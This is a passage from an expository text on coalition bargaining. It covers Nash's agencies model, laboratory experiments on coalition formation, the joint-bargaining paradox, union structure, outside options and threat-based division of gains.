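When the pair can earn 2/3, elected agents divide the total more equally than the Shapley value or the nucleolus does. When it can earn 1/3, the nucleolus divides the total equally, while the model's division already slightly favours the pair. Doubling what the pair can earn reduces player 3's share by less than 0.05 in the model, compared with 0.11 under the Shapley value and 0.17 under the nucleolus.

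When players 1 and 2 can earn 2/3 without player 3, they get 0.728 together, only 0.061 more. The method stops working when the amount they can earn alone reaches about 0.7, because the equations then have a solution only if player 3 accepts the pair's agent with a negative probability. Nash interprets this to mean that player 3 no longer gains anything by accepting that agent. He tried fixing the probability at zero, but the same problem soon arose with other numbers.

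This led him to distinguish games he calls "pro-cooperative", in which no two players would gain by allying against the third. Games in which every pair can earn more than 4/5 are the opposite kind, which he describes with the saying "two's company, three's a crowd". Any two players could learn to work together and leave the third with nothing, so the game has several stable outcomes and a single set of payoffs no longer describes it. The method is therefore least useful in games where players are most tempted to exclude someone.

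The results also depend on Nash's modelling choices, and he describes the model's design as a matter of "artistic discretion". Players might do better by reacting to an agent's past behaviour in some other way than Nash's acceptance rule, and he did not look for the best one. He also warns against building an arbitration formula into a model and then claiming to have derived it. His own rule that a pair splits its earnings equally when the second election fails is open to this objection. He suspects that the rule holds player 3 back in games where player 3 can earn something with either partner but the other two earn nothing together. If a pair's agent could divide its earnings freely, the agent might demand most of them.

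### Attorney-agents

Nash spent more than a year on a version in which the players hand their decisions to an outsider. He called the outsiders attorney-agents and thought of them as robots that work for the players they represent. The idea worked with two players, who achieved the same kind of cooperation as with elected agents. Both had to accept the same attorney-agent to reach the joint total, much as both players in the prisoner's dilemma have to sign up with a mediator.

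The attorney-agent model failed with three players. Players join in stages, so two of them can obtain an attorney-agent while the third is still alone. This became too profitable for the two, and no equilibrium remained in which players were reluctant to accept. A player who accepts a rival as agent gives up the chance to divide the total, and so has a reason to wait for a good offer. That reason is much weaker when the agent is a robot with no stake in the division.

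Nash later thought that his robots were unlike real attorneys because he had simply designed them to serve the players. Human lawyers compete with one another for clients, and he believed that this competition makes them work for their clients' true interests. But he did not model competing attorneys, and his diagnosis only partly fits the failure he describes. Competition might keep a lawyer loyal to two clients, but it would not obviously help the third player, because the two clients gain by leaving that player behind.

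### The Cologne experiment

The computed players follow a fixed formula, and Nash likened them to three robots. He considered experiments the proper way to find out how people play. In *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*, Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012) had people take part in the same kind of elections at Axel Ockenfels's laboratory in Cologne. Reinhard Selten, one of the four researchers, designed the procedure and chose ten three-player games that differed in how much pairs of players could earn.

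In the experiment, coalitions formed and paid out as in the model, but the participants did not have to set demands or follow an acceptance rule. They could vote for anyone for any reason, and an agent could divide the earnings in any way. Each group played its game for a limited number of rounds.

The elections were quite successful at producing efficient outcomes. An agent is tempted to keep a large share in any single round, but doing so makes the others less willing to cooperate later. Strong players, those with the most valuable partnerships, often balanced these considerations with a split close to the Shapley value and the nucleolus, so they took more than the weaker players within a round.

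Over all the rounds, the players' total payoffs differed little. Of the rules the researchers compared, equal division best predicted the payoffs of about 80% of the groups. Payoffs can be unequal in each round but equal in total if the players take turns as the agent. For example, if each of three players is the agent once, keeps 50 and gives the others 25 each, they all end with 100.

Nash and colleagues think that voting helped balance power regardless of a player's strength. Participants tended to vote out selfish agents, and they reciprocated good or bad treatment. A strong player could earn more than the others in a pair, but had only one vote and needed someone else's acceptance to become the agent.

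The experiment tests the election procedure better than it tests the 42 equations. In most of the ten games, pairs of players were worth so much that Nash could not easily compute what his model predicted. The payoffs were more equal than the Shapley value or the nucleolus would suggest, as they were in the game he computed with a pair worth 2/3. But people may also divide payoffs equally because they think it fair, and the robots in his model had no such motive.

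### Strong players whom nobody trusts

In both the model and the experiment, the agent divides the total after the others have accepted. In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) examined how this order affects a strong player when the same people do not keep meeting. Their 240 participants at Wuhan University played 15 rounds in groups of four. The computer reshuffled the groups and roles after each round, so players could not reward or punish a particular partner later.

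In each round, a coalition with more than half the votes won a prize. The strong player had 7 votes in some sessions and 9 in others, and each of the three weak players had 4. In either case, the strong player could win with any one partner, while the weak players could win without the strong player only if all three joined. A failed vote had a 5% chance of ending the game, compared with 10% in the experiment by Nash and colleagues.

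In some groups, players voted on a coalition and its division of the prize at the same time, so the division was binding. In others, players first formed a coalition and then voted on the division, which needed more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes. In a two-player coalition, a strong player with 7 votes has 64% of the votes and needs the partner's consent, while one with 9 votes has 69% and can take the entire prize.

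| Strong player's votes | Players agree on the division | Strong player is in the winning coalition | Strong player's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | with the coalition | 86% | 57% |
| 9 | with the coalition | 95% | 64% |
| 7 | afterwards | 93% | 47% |
| 9 | afterwards | 49% | 32% |

When the division was binding, the two extra votes made no significant difference. When the division came afterwards, they cut the strong player's chance of being in the winning coalition by almost half. The weak players had good reason to avoid a partner with 9 votes. A weak player who was its only partner received 26% of the prize on average, compared with a third in a coalition of the three weak players. In 43% of the pairs, the strong player offered its partner nothing. Even so, the 9-vote player's average share of 32% was higher than a weak player's 22%.

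Promises did not solve the problem. In some sessions, players could send messages about how they meant to divide the prize. Strong players with 9 votes asked for an average of 49% of the prize in these messages, but proposed to keep 70% once the coalition had formed. They were in the winning coalition 40% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 49% without messages.

The strong players in Cologne also divided the total after the others had accepted, but they faced the same people in the next round. Repetition plausibly explains why they fared better, although the experiments also differ in group size and voting rules. In Wuhan, a strong player could have gained by giving up some power, since the strong player earned more with 7 votes than with 9. With 7 votes, the partner had a veto, which made an offer of a fair share believable.

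Weak bargainers may avoid strong ones even before having a bad experience with them. Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021), in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, found that coalitions often left out the bargainer with the most resources, both in a psychology laboratory and on two online platforms. Strong bargainers claimed larger shares, and weak bargainers, expecting this, turned to one another from the outset.

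### Bargaining without an agent

A group can also agree on how to divide the payoff before anyone gives up their say in the joint decisions. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) compared fixed and freer procedures for this in four-player games in *An experimental Nash program*. The title refers to Nash's proposal to explain cooperative agreements by the players' separate moves that lead to them.

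In one of the fixed procedures, a randomly chosen player proposes a division. If anyone rejects it, the proposer leaves with what they can earn alone and the others continue. In another, players take turns naming the amount for which they would join a coalition. In theory, both procedures lead everyone to cooperate in the games tested, with average payoffs equal to the Shapley value. But in any one round, a player's payoff depends heavily on the order of moves. In a three-player example with a total of 100, player 1 gets 40 for moving first under the second procedure and 10 for moving last.

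Nash had already objected to models in which a random draw decides who makes a proposal, because they leave out an element of "free enterprise". In his own model, every player always has an offer open and decides when to accept one.

The freer procedures in the experiment are closer to this idea. For five to six minutes, any player could make, change or withdraw a proposal, and a coalition formed only when all its members approved. Chessa and colleagues compared 344 students at Osaka University who used these procedures with 176 students who had used the fixed procedures in earlier sessions. In the first of the four games, all four players reached an agreement in 34 of 44 groups with free offers, 39 of 42 groups with free offers and chat, and 25 of 40 groups with the fixed offer procedure. However, free offers made no significant difference in two of the games.

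The freer groups did better in the end because they could revise their offers, and offers closer to an equal division were more likely to win everyone's approval. In one group, player 4 first proposed 25, 25 and 23 for the others and 27 for player 4. After almost four minutes of offers and counter-offers, the group settled on 25 each. The freer groups' first proposals were no better. In the first game, only 27% of the groups without chat and 55% of those with it agreed on the first offer, compared with 63% under the fixed procedure.

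These groups had no agents to vote out and their members changed every round, yet they still moved towards equality. So the balance of power that Nash and colleagues credit to voting may only partly explain the equal payoffs in Cologne. The tendency towards equality had limits. In one of the Osaka games, player 1 contributed nothing and the other three could earn the full total of 100 alone. With free offers and no chat, 27 of 44 groups formed a coalition without player 1. Under the fixed procedure, only 7 of 40 did. Chessa and colleagues attribute this difference to the risk for the proposer, who would have had to leave the talks with only their own earnings if a proposal to exclude player 1 was rejected.

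## When bargaining as a single bloc helps or hurts its members

A coalition can also let its coordinator bargain with outsiders on behalf of all its members, as trade unions and buying groups do. Outsiders then deal with the coalition as a single party, or bloc. In the simplest bargaining problem, this makes the members weaker, although most people expect it to make them stronger.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

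Suppose three parties can share £100 if they all agree on the division, and get nothing otherwise. The Nash bargaining solution gives each of them £33.33. If parties 2 and 3 appoint one negotiator, the bargaining has only two sides, and the solution gives each side £50. Parties 2 and 3 then get £25 each, and party 1 gains £16.67 without doing anything. The economist John Harsanyi described this effect in 1977, and it became known as the joint-bargaining paradox.

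The joint bargaining paradox can persist even when a solution doesn't treat two people as if they were one. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, propose a solution in which a bloc's preferences combine those of all its members. The paradox remains whenever nobody can earn anything without everyone's agreement.

*Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, by Chae and Heidhues, shows the reason most clearly. It builds on an idea from Frederik Zeuthen's 1930 work. A party that insists on its demand risks a breakdown of the talks. Zeuthen compared how much risk each party would accept, and the party willing to accept less has to concede. Chae and Heidhues express this as the amount of money a party would give up to remove a small risk of breakdown. The talks end when this amount is the same on every side.

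The amount a risk-neutral party would pay to remove a given risk depends only on what it stands to lose. Three parties who each expect £33.33 would each pay about 33p to remove a 1% risk of losing it, so none of them has to concede. For a bloc, Chae and Heidhues add up what the members would pay. If parties 2 and 3 formed a bloc and tried to keep their £66.67, they would pay 67p to remove the risk, while party 1 would pay only 33p. The bloc has more to lose, so it concedes until each side has £50.

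### Members who keep their right to talk

Chae and Heidhues also explain the paradox by saying that merging members exchange several "rights to talk" for one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines this right as the right to make a proposal.

His model uses random proposers, like the fixed offer procedure that Chessa and colleagues tested. A rejected proposer may have to leave the talks, and in the £100 problem nobody then gets anything. The others will accept slightly less than they hoped for to avoid this risk, which gives the proposer an advantage. With three separate parties, each proposes a third of the time and expects a third of the money. If blocs are equally likely to propose whatever their size, merging parties 2 and 3 cuts their combined chance of proposing from two thirds to half, and their combined share falls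 by the same amount.

Vidal-Puga instead makes a bloc's chance of proposing proportional to its number of members. Parties 2 and 3 still propose two-thirds of the time and get two-thirds of the money, so merging does not reduce their share.

He applies the rule to an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which three traders have private information. Traders 1 and 2 can earn 2 as a pair, trader 3 can earn 2.69 alone, and all three can earn 5.19 together. If everyone bargains separately, the Shapley value gives traders 1 and 2 a total of 2.27. If they form a bloc with a single right to talk, they get 2 plus half of the 0.5 surplus, for a total of 2.25, so they lose slightly by uniting. If the bloc keeps both members' rights to talk, they get two-thirds of the surplus, for a total of 2.33.

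The appropriate solution depends on the bargaining procedure. A single negotiator with one seat at the table fits Chae and Heidhues's assumptions better, while Vidal-Puga's rule fits an assembly in which larger groups have more opportunities to make proposals. But Vidal-Puga's rule rewards a bloc for taking in members who contribute nothing. Suppose players 1 and 2 can earn 1 if they agree, so that each expects 1/2. Player 2 then forms a bloc with player 3, who adds nothing to any coalition. Vidal-Puga's formula now gives 7/12 to player 2, 1/12 to player 3 and 1/3 to player 1. Vidal-Puga argues that a player like player 3 may really have bargaining power, but player 1 would have good reason to reject a procedure that lets the other side grow stronger by adding such members.

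Members could also sign a binding contract to share their earnings and still bargain individually. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* reports an earlier result with Watanabe for players who value money in proportion to its amount. If coalition members can sign such a contract, forming the coalition does not change the division. The loss in the paradox therefore comes from appointing a single representative, which a coalition free to make any contract does not have to do.

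### When workers gain by uniting

So far, every party could block the entire deal. Suppose instead that an employer and two workers produce 1 together, the employer and one worker produce *x*, and every other coalition produces nothing.

If the workers bargain separately, the Shapley value gives each of them the average of what they add across the six possible joining orders. A worker adds *x* in the one order where they join right after the employer and before the other worker, 1 − *x* in the two orders where they join last, and nothing in the three where they join before the employer. Each worker therefore gets (2 − *x*)/6, and together they get (2 − *x*)/3. If they unite, the employer and the bloc can produce nothing without each other, so each side gets 1/2.

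| Output with one worker (*x*) | Workers' total if separate | Workers' total as a bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The two workers gain by uniting exactly when *x* is greater than 1/2. The first row is the joint-bargaining paradox again, since production needs all three. When *x* is small, the workers are complements, like a surgeon and an anaesthetist. Either can stop production by refusing, so uniting leaves them with one chance to do so instead of two. When *x* is large, the workers are substitutes, like two cashiers, and the second adds less than the first. Uniting helps them because an employer who fails to agree with one cashier can otherwise carry on with the other, which keeps both their wages low.

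In *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, Horn and Wolinsky (1988) found the same pattern in a model of the bargaining process itself. Before negotiating with a firm, two groups of workers choose to form a joint union if they are substitutes and separate unions if they are complements.

Rival buyers are in a similar position to substitutable workers. In Montero Garcia (1998), *A Bargaining Game with Coalition Formation*, a seller owns one object but places no value on it. Suppose it is worth £60 to one buyer and £100 to another. If everyone bargains separately, the price is £80, so the £100 buyer gains £20 and the £60 buyer gets nothing. If the buyers form a cartel, the price falls to £50 and they share a gain of £50. However, the seller can prevent the cartel by forming a coalition with one buyer first. In equilibrium, each of the three pairs forms with probability 1/3,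 however little the weaker buyer would pay for the object.

The workers' payoffs here also depend on who holds the right to propose. In Lee (2013), *Bargaining and Buyout*, one worker can pay the other to hand over their place in the talks, which creates a union even though the workers produce nothing without the employer. Lee's results cover the case where *x* is 1 and all three players start with the same chance of proposing. Each worker expects 2/9 if the buyer also takes over the other worker's chance to propose, and 1/6, the Shapley value, if not.

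A bloc can also gain as a whole while one part of it loses. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, study two groups of workers whose unions bargain over wages and employment at the same time. They find that at least one group does better with its own union, even if the two groups are not complements. A joint union moderates its demands because a higher wage for one group leaves the firm with less to offer the other. It may even favour one group so heavily that the other gets only the competitive wage.

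Upmann and Müller use this result to explain why some professions have left larger unions. German hospital doctors negotiated their own agreement for the first time in 2006, and train drivers fought Deutsche Bahn for almost a year to get one. In July 2011, South Korea began to allow several unions in one company, and its Labor Relations Commission dealt with more than 600 cases about them in the next 14 months. These examples fit the theory but do not test it, because workers may leave a union for other reasons.

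### Bargaining with several outsiders

Each member of a bloc may have a separate deal to make with a different outsider. Chae and Heidhues study two cities, in each of which a cable television operator bargains with a local broadcaster over the profit from carrying the broadcaster's channel. American law has allowed broadcasters to demand payment for carriage since 1992. If the operators merge, each broadcaster still faces one opponent. The merged operators therefore do not give up a right to block a shared deal, and they can gain in two ways.

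The first is the fall-back position effect. If the talks in one city fail, the merged company still has its income from the other. Many people worry less about losing a given sum when they have other income, so the company can bargain more boldly. The second is the risk-sharing effect. The two owners split the loss from a failed deal. Two people who each risk £50 may together pay less to avoid the risk than one person would pay to avoid risking £100.

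How much each effect contributes depends on the operators' attitudes to risk. If they are risk-neutral, neither effect exists. If everyone's utility is the square root of money, the whole gain comes from the fall-back position effect. In that case, with two equal markets, the operators' share of the profit rises from 50% to 63% under Chae and Heidhues's formula.

The members also have to divide this gain. If they can sign a binding contract beforehand, they can ensure that both benefit, so a profitable bloc will always form. Without one, they bargain over the money after it arrives, when what each could have earned alone no longer counts. An operator from a large market may then expect to get less than it would alone and refuse to merge.

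### Loosely and fully integrated governments

*Hanging Together or Hanged Separately* (Konrad and Cusack, 2014) compares ways for a bloc to decide whether to accept an offer. In its model, two governments each want a concession from an outside country, such as information about their citizens' bank accounts in a tax haven. Each government alone knows how much the concession is worth to it, and that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The outside country names its prices, and the governments can only accept or refuse.

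If the governments decide separately, the outsider's best price is 1/2. In a loosely integrated group, each government has a veto over both deals. In a fully integrated one, they tell each other their true valuations, accept if the two concessions are together worth the total price, and make payments to each other to share the gain equally. When the two valuations are independent, Konrad and Cusack's formulas give these results:

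| How the governments decide | Price per concession | Chance of a deal | Gain per government | Outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.50 | 50% for each | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Loosely integrated | 0.33 | 44% for both | 0.148 | 0.296 |
| Fully integrated | 0.41 | 67% for both | 0.137 | 0.544 |

The loosely integrated governments do best. Each can block the other's deal as well as its own, so the outsider loses both sales if either refuses. It therefore lowers its price to make refusal less likely. Loose integration adds vetoes, whereas the negotiator in the joint-bargaining paradox replaces two vetoes with one. But many worthwhile deals fail. Together, the governments gain less than 0.05 from loose integration, while the outsider loses more than 0.2. Fewer deals fail under full integration, because a government that badly wants its concession can compensate one that does not.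 Even the outsider is then better off than when it deals with the governments separately.

These advantages depend on how the valuations are related. If both governments always value their concessions equally, neither kind of bloc gets a better price than a government alone. If the valuations always add up to 1, the outsider can charge a fully integrated pair 1 and leave it with no gain.

The governments also have to keep to the joint decision, but one that likes its own offer is tempted to accept it even though its partner has refused. The model assumes that this cannot happen, but Konrad and Cusack warn that many institutions are too weak to prevent it. The European Union has used several of these arrangements. Its members usually negotiate tax treaties separately, but the 2010 rescue packages for Greece required unanimity.

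### Whom a bloc should appoint

In 1956, Thomas Schelling argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. He saw that people can bind themselves by using an agent whose instructions are hard to change or whose interests differ from their own. A bloc might therefore want a negotiator who cares less about a deal than its members do.

Suppose a bloc wants to buy a licence worth 100 to its members. The seller's cost is 0 or 40, with equal probability, and both negotiators learn which it is before they meet. They agree on the price halfway between this cost and the most the bloc's negotiator will pay. If the cost is higher than that maximum, there is no deal.

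| Most the negotiator will pay | Price if the cost is 0 | Price if the cost is 40 | Members' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 | 65 |
| 10 | 5 | no deal | 47.5 |

The members do best with a negotiator who is tougher than they are, but not so tough that the talks often fail. The seller can appoint a tough negotiator too. If the seller's negotiator insists on at least 60 and the bloc's will pay at most 50, the bloc gets nothing. Appointing a tough negotiator works only if the members cannot overrule the negotiator when the talks are about to fail, and the seller knows this.

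A bloc can bargain toughly without appointing a tough negotiator. In *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group*, Anesi and Buisseret (2023) point out in their review of earlier work that a group that needs unanimity in effect bargains like its most aggressive member, because that member is the last to accept. A contract can have the same effect. In an example by Imai, three players divide a sum of 1, and players 2 and 3 are more averse to risk than player 1. Bargaining separately, the three get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If player 3 represents the pair, the pair's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But if both stay in the talks and sign a contract that pays player 3 in proportion to the square of their total, the pair gets 2/3. Player 3's utility is the square root of money, so under this contract it rises in proportion to the total, and player 3 bargains as boldly as player 1. If the contract pays player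 3 5/8 of the square, player 3 gets 5/18 and player 2 gets 7/18, both more than the 1/4 they get separately.

A strong bargaining position can make a side more cautious. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, the side with the larger share has less reason to be tough because it would lose more if the talks broke down. This pushes the two sides towards an equal split.

Anesi and Buisseret find another reason why groups bargain hard, which applies even without a tough delegate. In their model, a group makes repeated offers to an outsider who privately knows whether a concession would cost it a little or a lot. A generous offer is certain to succeed. A low offer succeeds only if the cost is low, but the outsider's answer reveals the cost. Once the members know the cost, they all want the lowest offer that the outsider will accept. Until then, those who value a deal highly want to make a generous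 offer, while the others want to gamble on a low one. A member who may not control later offers therefore has a reason to make a low offer now, because learning the cost prevents later disagreements within the group. As a result, every member favours tougher offers than they would make alone.

This makes the talks more likely to fail, so the members who most want a deal hand their say to a more moderate member. That member makes risky offers as long as others might control later ones, but would make generous offers if sure of controlling them all. In the long run, one member holds all the authority. Members may therefore accept a single coordinator to make their bloc less aggressive, whereas Schelling's bargainers use an agent to be tougher.

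Anesi and Buisseret's example of bargaining between groups is the American rail dispute that began in 2019. Ten unions negotiated as one bloc, and more than thirty railroads negotiated as another. The dispute ended in December 2022, after the president and Congress intervened.

### Hospital systems and insurers

Hospital systems, which are groups of hospitals that belong to one organization, offer a way to test whether blocs get better terms. In the United States, hospitals negotiate their prices with insurers, and those in systems tend to get higher prices than independent ones. One possible explanation is that nearby hospitals are substitutes, so an insurer that loses all of them at once has nowhere to send its patients. The system then gains by removing the insurer's alternative, as the union of two cashiers does. Another is that a system gets a larger percentage of whatever its hospitals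 are worth to the insurer.

Lewis and Pflum (2015), in *Diagnosing Hospital System Bargaining Power in Managed Care Networks*, estimated that differences in bargaining power account for more of the price gap than differences in local concentration do. A regulator who looks only at whether merging hospitals compete for the same patients would therefore miss the larger part of the effect.

The finding agrees with Chae and Heidhues's prediction that a bloc can gain even when its members work in separate markets, but it does not show that the two effects they describe cause the gain. Lewis and Pflum suggest the simpler possibility that a system can give its hospitals information and support during contract negotiations, and their follow-up study, *Hospital systems and bargaining power*, repeats it. A hospital might then get a better price because its negotiator is better informed, even if it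 fears a breakdown in talks as much as before.

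## Outside options and threats in the division of gains

A party can also get better terms by improving its fallback payoff. How much this helps depends on whether the fallback is a disagreement payoff or an outside option. Suppose Ann and Ben, who are equally patient, divide 10 between them. Ben gets nothing without a deal, but Ann has a fallback. Each cell lists Ann's share first.

| Ann's fallback | As a disagreement payoff | As an outside option |
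|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 3 | 6.5, 3.5 | 5, 5 |
| 6 | 8, 2 | 6, 4 |

The middle column shows the Nash bargaining solution. The last column follows the outside-option principle, under which an outside option matters only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying in the talks. If it is, the party gets the option's value and no share of the remaining surplus.

### Why leaving differs from waiting

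The principle comes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers. Ann proposes a division, and Ben accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round, which Ann can then accept or counter. The talks can go on forever, but each round of delay reduces the value of the money by, say, 10%.

Let *x* be what a proposer can keep. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth 0.9*x* now. The proposer therefore has to offer 0.9*x* and keeps *x* = 10 − 0.9*x*, or about 5.26, so the responder gets about 4.74. As the loss from delay shrinks toward zero, the advantage of proposing first disappears and each share approaches 5.

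Now suppose Ann can respond to an offer by leaving with 3. Ben still offers her 4.74, because he knows that if she refused, she would do better by making a counter-offer than by leaving. If she could leave with 6, she would turn down anything less, so Ben would offer 6. When Ann proposes, she could keep 6.4, because Ben would accept 3.6 now rather than wait a round for 4. This advantage from proposing also disappears as the loss from delay shrinks.

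A disagreement payoff works differently from an outside option because Ann does not choose when to take it. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 how alternating offers lead to Nash's formula, and how the right disagreement point depends on why the parties want to settle. Suppose delay costs nothing, but each refusal carries a 10% risk that the talks collapse and leave Ann with 3 and Ben with 0. Ben now has more to lose from every refusal. Ann gets 6.68 if she proposes first and 6.32 if he does, and both approach 6.5 as the risk shrinks.

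If the parties want to settle because they are impatient, the disagreement point is what they earn while they are still arguing. The three hauliers earn 12 together. If the first firm keeps serving its regular customers during the talks and earns 3 a day from them, that 3 is its disagreement point and it gets 6 of the 12. If it instead earns nothing during the talks but could join a rival pool that pays 3, the outside-option principle suggests 4 for each firm, because an equal share of the 12 is already worth more than 3. If the rival pool offered 6, the firm's share would rise to 6 and its partners would get 3 each. With three parties, however, alternating offers have many equilibria, so this division is less certain than the one between Ann and Ben.

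The principle also depends on when a party can leave. In the model, Ann can leave only in response to Ben's offers. If she could also leave right after he rejected one of her offers, she could present that offer as final. Her threat to leave would still be empty if her outside option were worth 3, but an outside option worth 6 could support a range of divisions, including some that give her much more than 6.

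### How people respond to fallback payoffs

Economists have often treated outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula, which would give Ann 8 instead of 6 in the last row of the table. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this method against the outside-option principle in a laboratory and found that the principle performed well in comparison.

The theory of disagreement payoffs has been less accurate. It predicts that an extra unit of disagreement payoff raises a party's share by half a unit and lowers the other party's by the same amount. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had people bargain against changing opponents, with new disagreement payoffs drawn at random each time. Everyone knew both payoffs and the sum to be divided. Participants responded only about half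 as much as predicted, both to their own disagreement payoff and to their opponent's. At that rate, Ann would get about 5.75 instead of 6.5 with her disagreement payoff of 3.

One explanation is that people are drawn to equal splits, either because equal splits seem fair or because they are the easiest to agree on. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, looked for conditions in which this attraction is weaker. Participants now earned their disagreement payoffs by doing a simple, repetitive task. About a quarter of the time, one bargainer's disagreement payoff was more than half the total, so that person would have earned less from an equal split than from not agreeing.

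In some pairs, both members made a single demand at the same time, and they got their disagreement payoffs if the demands added up to more than the total. Other pairs could exchange offers freely until time ran out.

| | Neither disagreement payoff exceeds half the total | One exceeds half |
|---|---|---|
| **One simultaneous demand each** | Response far below the prediction | Larger response, but still well below |
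| **Free offers** | Larger response, but still below | Response about as predicted |

An equal split is attractive when bargainers make simultaneous demands, because each has to guess what the other will ask for. They can reach another division if they can make offers freely, but they took full advantage of their bargaining positions only when an equal split would have left one of them worse off than no deal.

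Earlier experiments had shown how strongly equal splits can attract bargainers. Anbarci and Feltovich report that Hoffman and Spitzer in 1982 gave one bargainer a disagreement payoff of around 80% of the total and still saw many equal splits. Those participants sat face to face and had to jointly sign a record of their agreement, which may have made them more generous. In a 2001 experiment by Güth and colleagues, proposers could demand either 85% of the money or one fixed alternative. They chose 85% much less often when the alternative was exactly 50% than when it was 45% or 55%.

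### When the power to exclude someone pays

A group member's fallback may be a deal with only some of the others. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, studied this with 144 students in Zurich. In the main game, a big player and two small players could earn 100 points together. The big player could earn a smaller amount with only one small player, and nobody could earn anything without the big player. Each group had five minutes to chat, make proposals and agree. The students played five rounds in changing groups, and those who had done better in an earlier task were more likely to be the big player.

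The researchers varied what the big player could earn with one partner. The table compares the big player's average payoff with what it would receive under two standard rules for dividing a coalition's earnings.

| Big player and one small player can earn | Average payoff of the big player | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 37 | 33 |
| 30 | 35 | 43 | 33 |
| 90 | 41 | 63 | 90 |

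Raising the pair's earnings from 10 to 30 made no significant difference, but raising them to 90 gave the big player about 6.5 points more than in the first game. The outside-option principle offers an explanation. A pair that splits 30 equally gets 15 each, less than the 33 each member gets from an equal three-way split, so the big player's threat to exclude someone is not believable. A pair that splits 90 equally gets 45 each, which makes the threat believable. On this reasoning, the threat should start to matter when the pair earns about 67, but the experiment included no games between 30 and 90 to test this.

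Even with 90, equal three-way splits were the most common result. Every big player who got more than 50 excluded a small player, which wasted 10 points. Many of these deals came in the last seconds, after the small players had competed to offer better terms. Proposals that included everyone but gave the big player a large share failed.

Students in a separate game also gave money to a player who contributed nothing. Two players could earn 100 without the third, and both the Shapley value and the nucleolus assign the third player 0. The third player got about 20 on average and received something in 48 of 60 rounds.

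A coordinator that applied one of these rules would therefore often divide the gains more unequally than the members themselves would. Members may not want that, even if they would accept the coordinator's decisions on everything else.

### Choosing a threat

So far, the parties' fallbacks have been fixed. In a 1953 paper, Nash let the parties choose their own. Before bargaining, each player in his model announces a threat, the action they will take if the talks fail. These threats determine the disagreement point. Nash stressed that something must force the players to carry out their threats.

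In the following game, Row chooses between the top and bottom rows and Column between the left and right columns. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |

Top and Left are an equilibrium, give both players their best payoff and produce the highest total, 8. Even so, if the players can pay each other, Row can commit to playing Bottom unless Column pays. Column would then get 0 with either action, and would threaten to play Right because that leaves Row with 1 instead of 3. The disagreement point is now (1, 0). Splitting the surplus of 7 equally gives Row 4.5 and Column 3.5. The players still choose Top and Left, and Column pays Row 0.5.

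The formula for an equal split of the surplus shows why these are the best threats. With two players, it gives Row

*d*₁ + (*V* − *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2 = *V*/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

The division depends on the disagreement payoffs only through the difference between them, Row's minus Column's. Row wants to make this difference as large as possible and Column as small as possible, so the choice of threats is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A threat that would hurt both sides equally does not change the division. Bottom is a useful threat for Row because, if Column plays Left, it lowers Row's payoff by 1 and Column's by 4.

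Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai, two of the four researchers who proved the commitment folk theorem, later turned this reasoning into a general rule called the cooperative-competitive value. The rule splits every outcome into a common part, the average of the two payoffs, and a competitive part, Row's payoff minus Column's, divided by two. Row's payoff is the sum of the two parts, and Column's is the common part minus the competitive part.

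| Outcome | Payoffs | Common part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Top, Right | 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bottom, Left | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bottom, Right | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The players cooperate on the common part and choose its maximum, 4. They compete over the other part as a zero-sum game. Row can guarantee 0.5 by playing Bottom, but only −0.5 by playing Top, and Column can hold Row to 0.5 by playing Right. The value is therefore 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 for Row and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 for Column, the same as in the threat game.

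This division depends on members being able to pay one another. No outcome of the original game gives Row more than 4, so without payments Row would gain nothing from the threat. A coordinator that can move money between members lets them compensate one another, as the two jobs on the fast machine could have done, but also gives them a reason to threaten one another.

### Threats by coalitions

Elon Kohlberg and Abraham Neyman extended the value to any number of players. For every coalition, they imagine a zero-sum contest in which its members act as one player and everyone else acts as the opponent. The coalition tries to maximise its total payoff minus the outsiders' total, and the outsiders try to minimise that difference. The resulting difference is the coalition's threat power. All *n* players together face no outsiders, so their threat power is the highest total they can earn.

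A player's value is the average of *n* numbers, one for each coalition size from 1 to *n*. Each number is the average threat power of the coalitions of that size that include the player. In the game between Row and Column, threat power is 1 for Row alone and 8 for the two together, so Row's value is again 4.5.

Suppose three firms each earn 4 if they leave one another alone. Firms 1 and 2 can block the road to firm 3's depot, but only by acting together. The blockade costs each of them 1 and costs firm 3 its entire 4.

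| Coalition | Best the coalition can do against the others | Threat power |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 alone | 4 against 8 | −4 |
| Firm 2 alone | 4 against 8 | −4 |
| Firm 3 alone | 0 against 6 | −6 |
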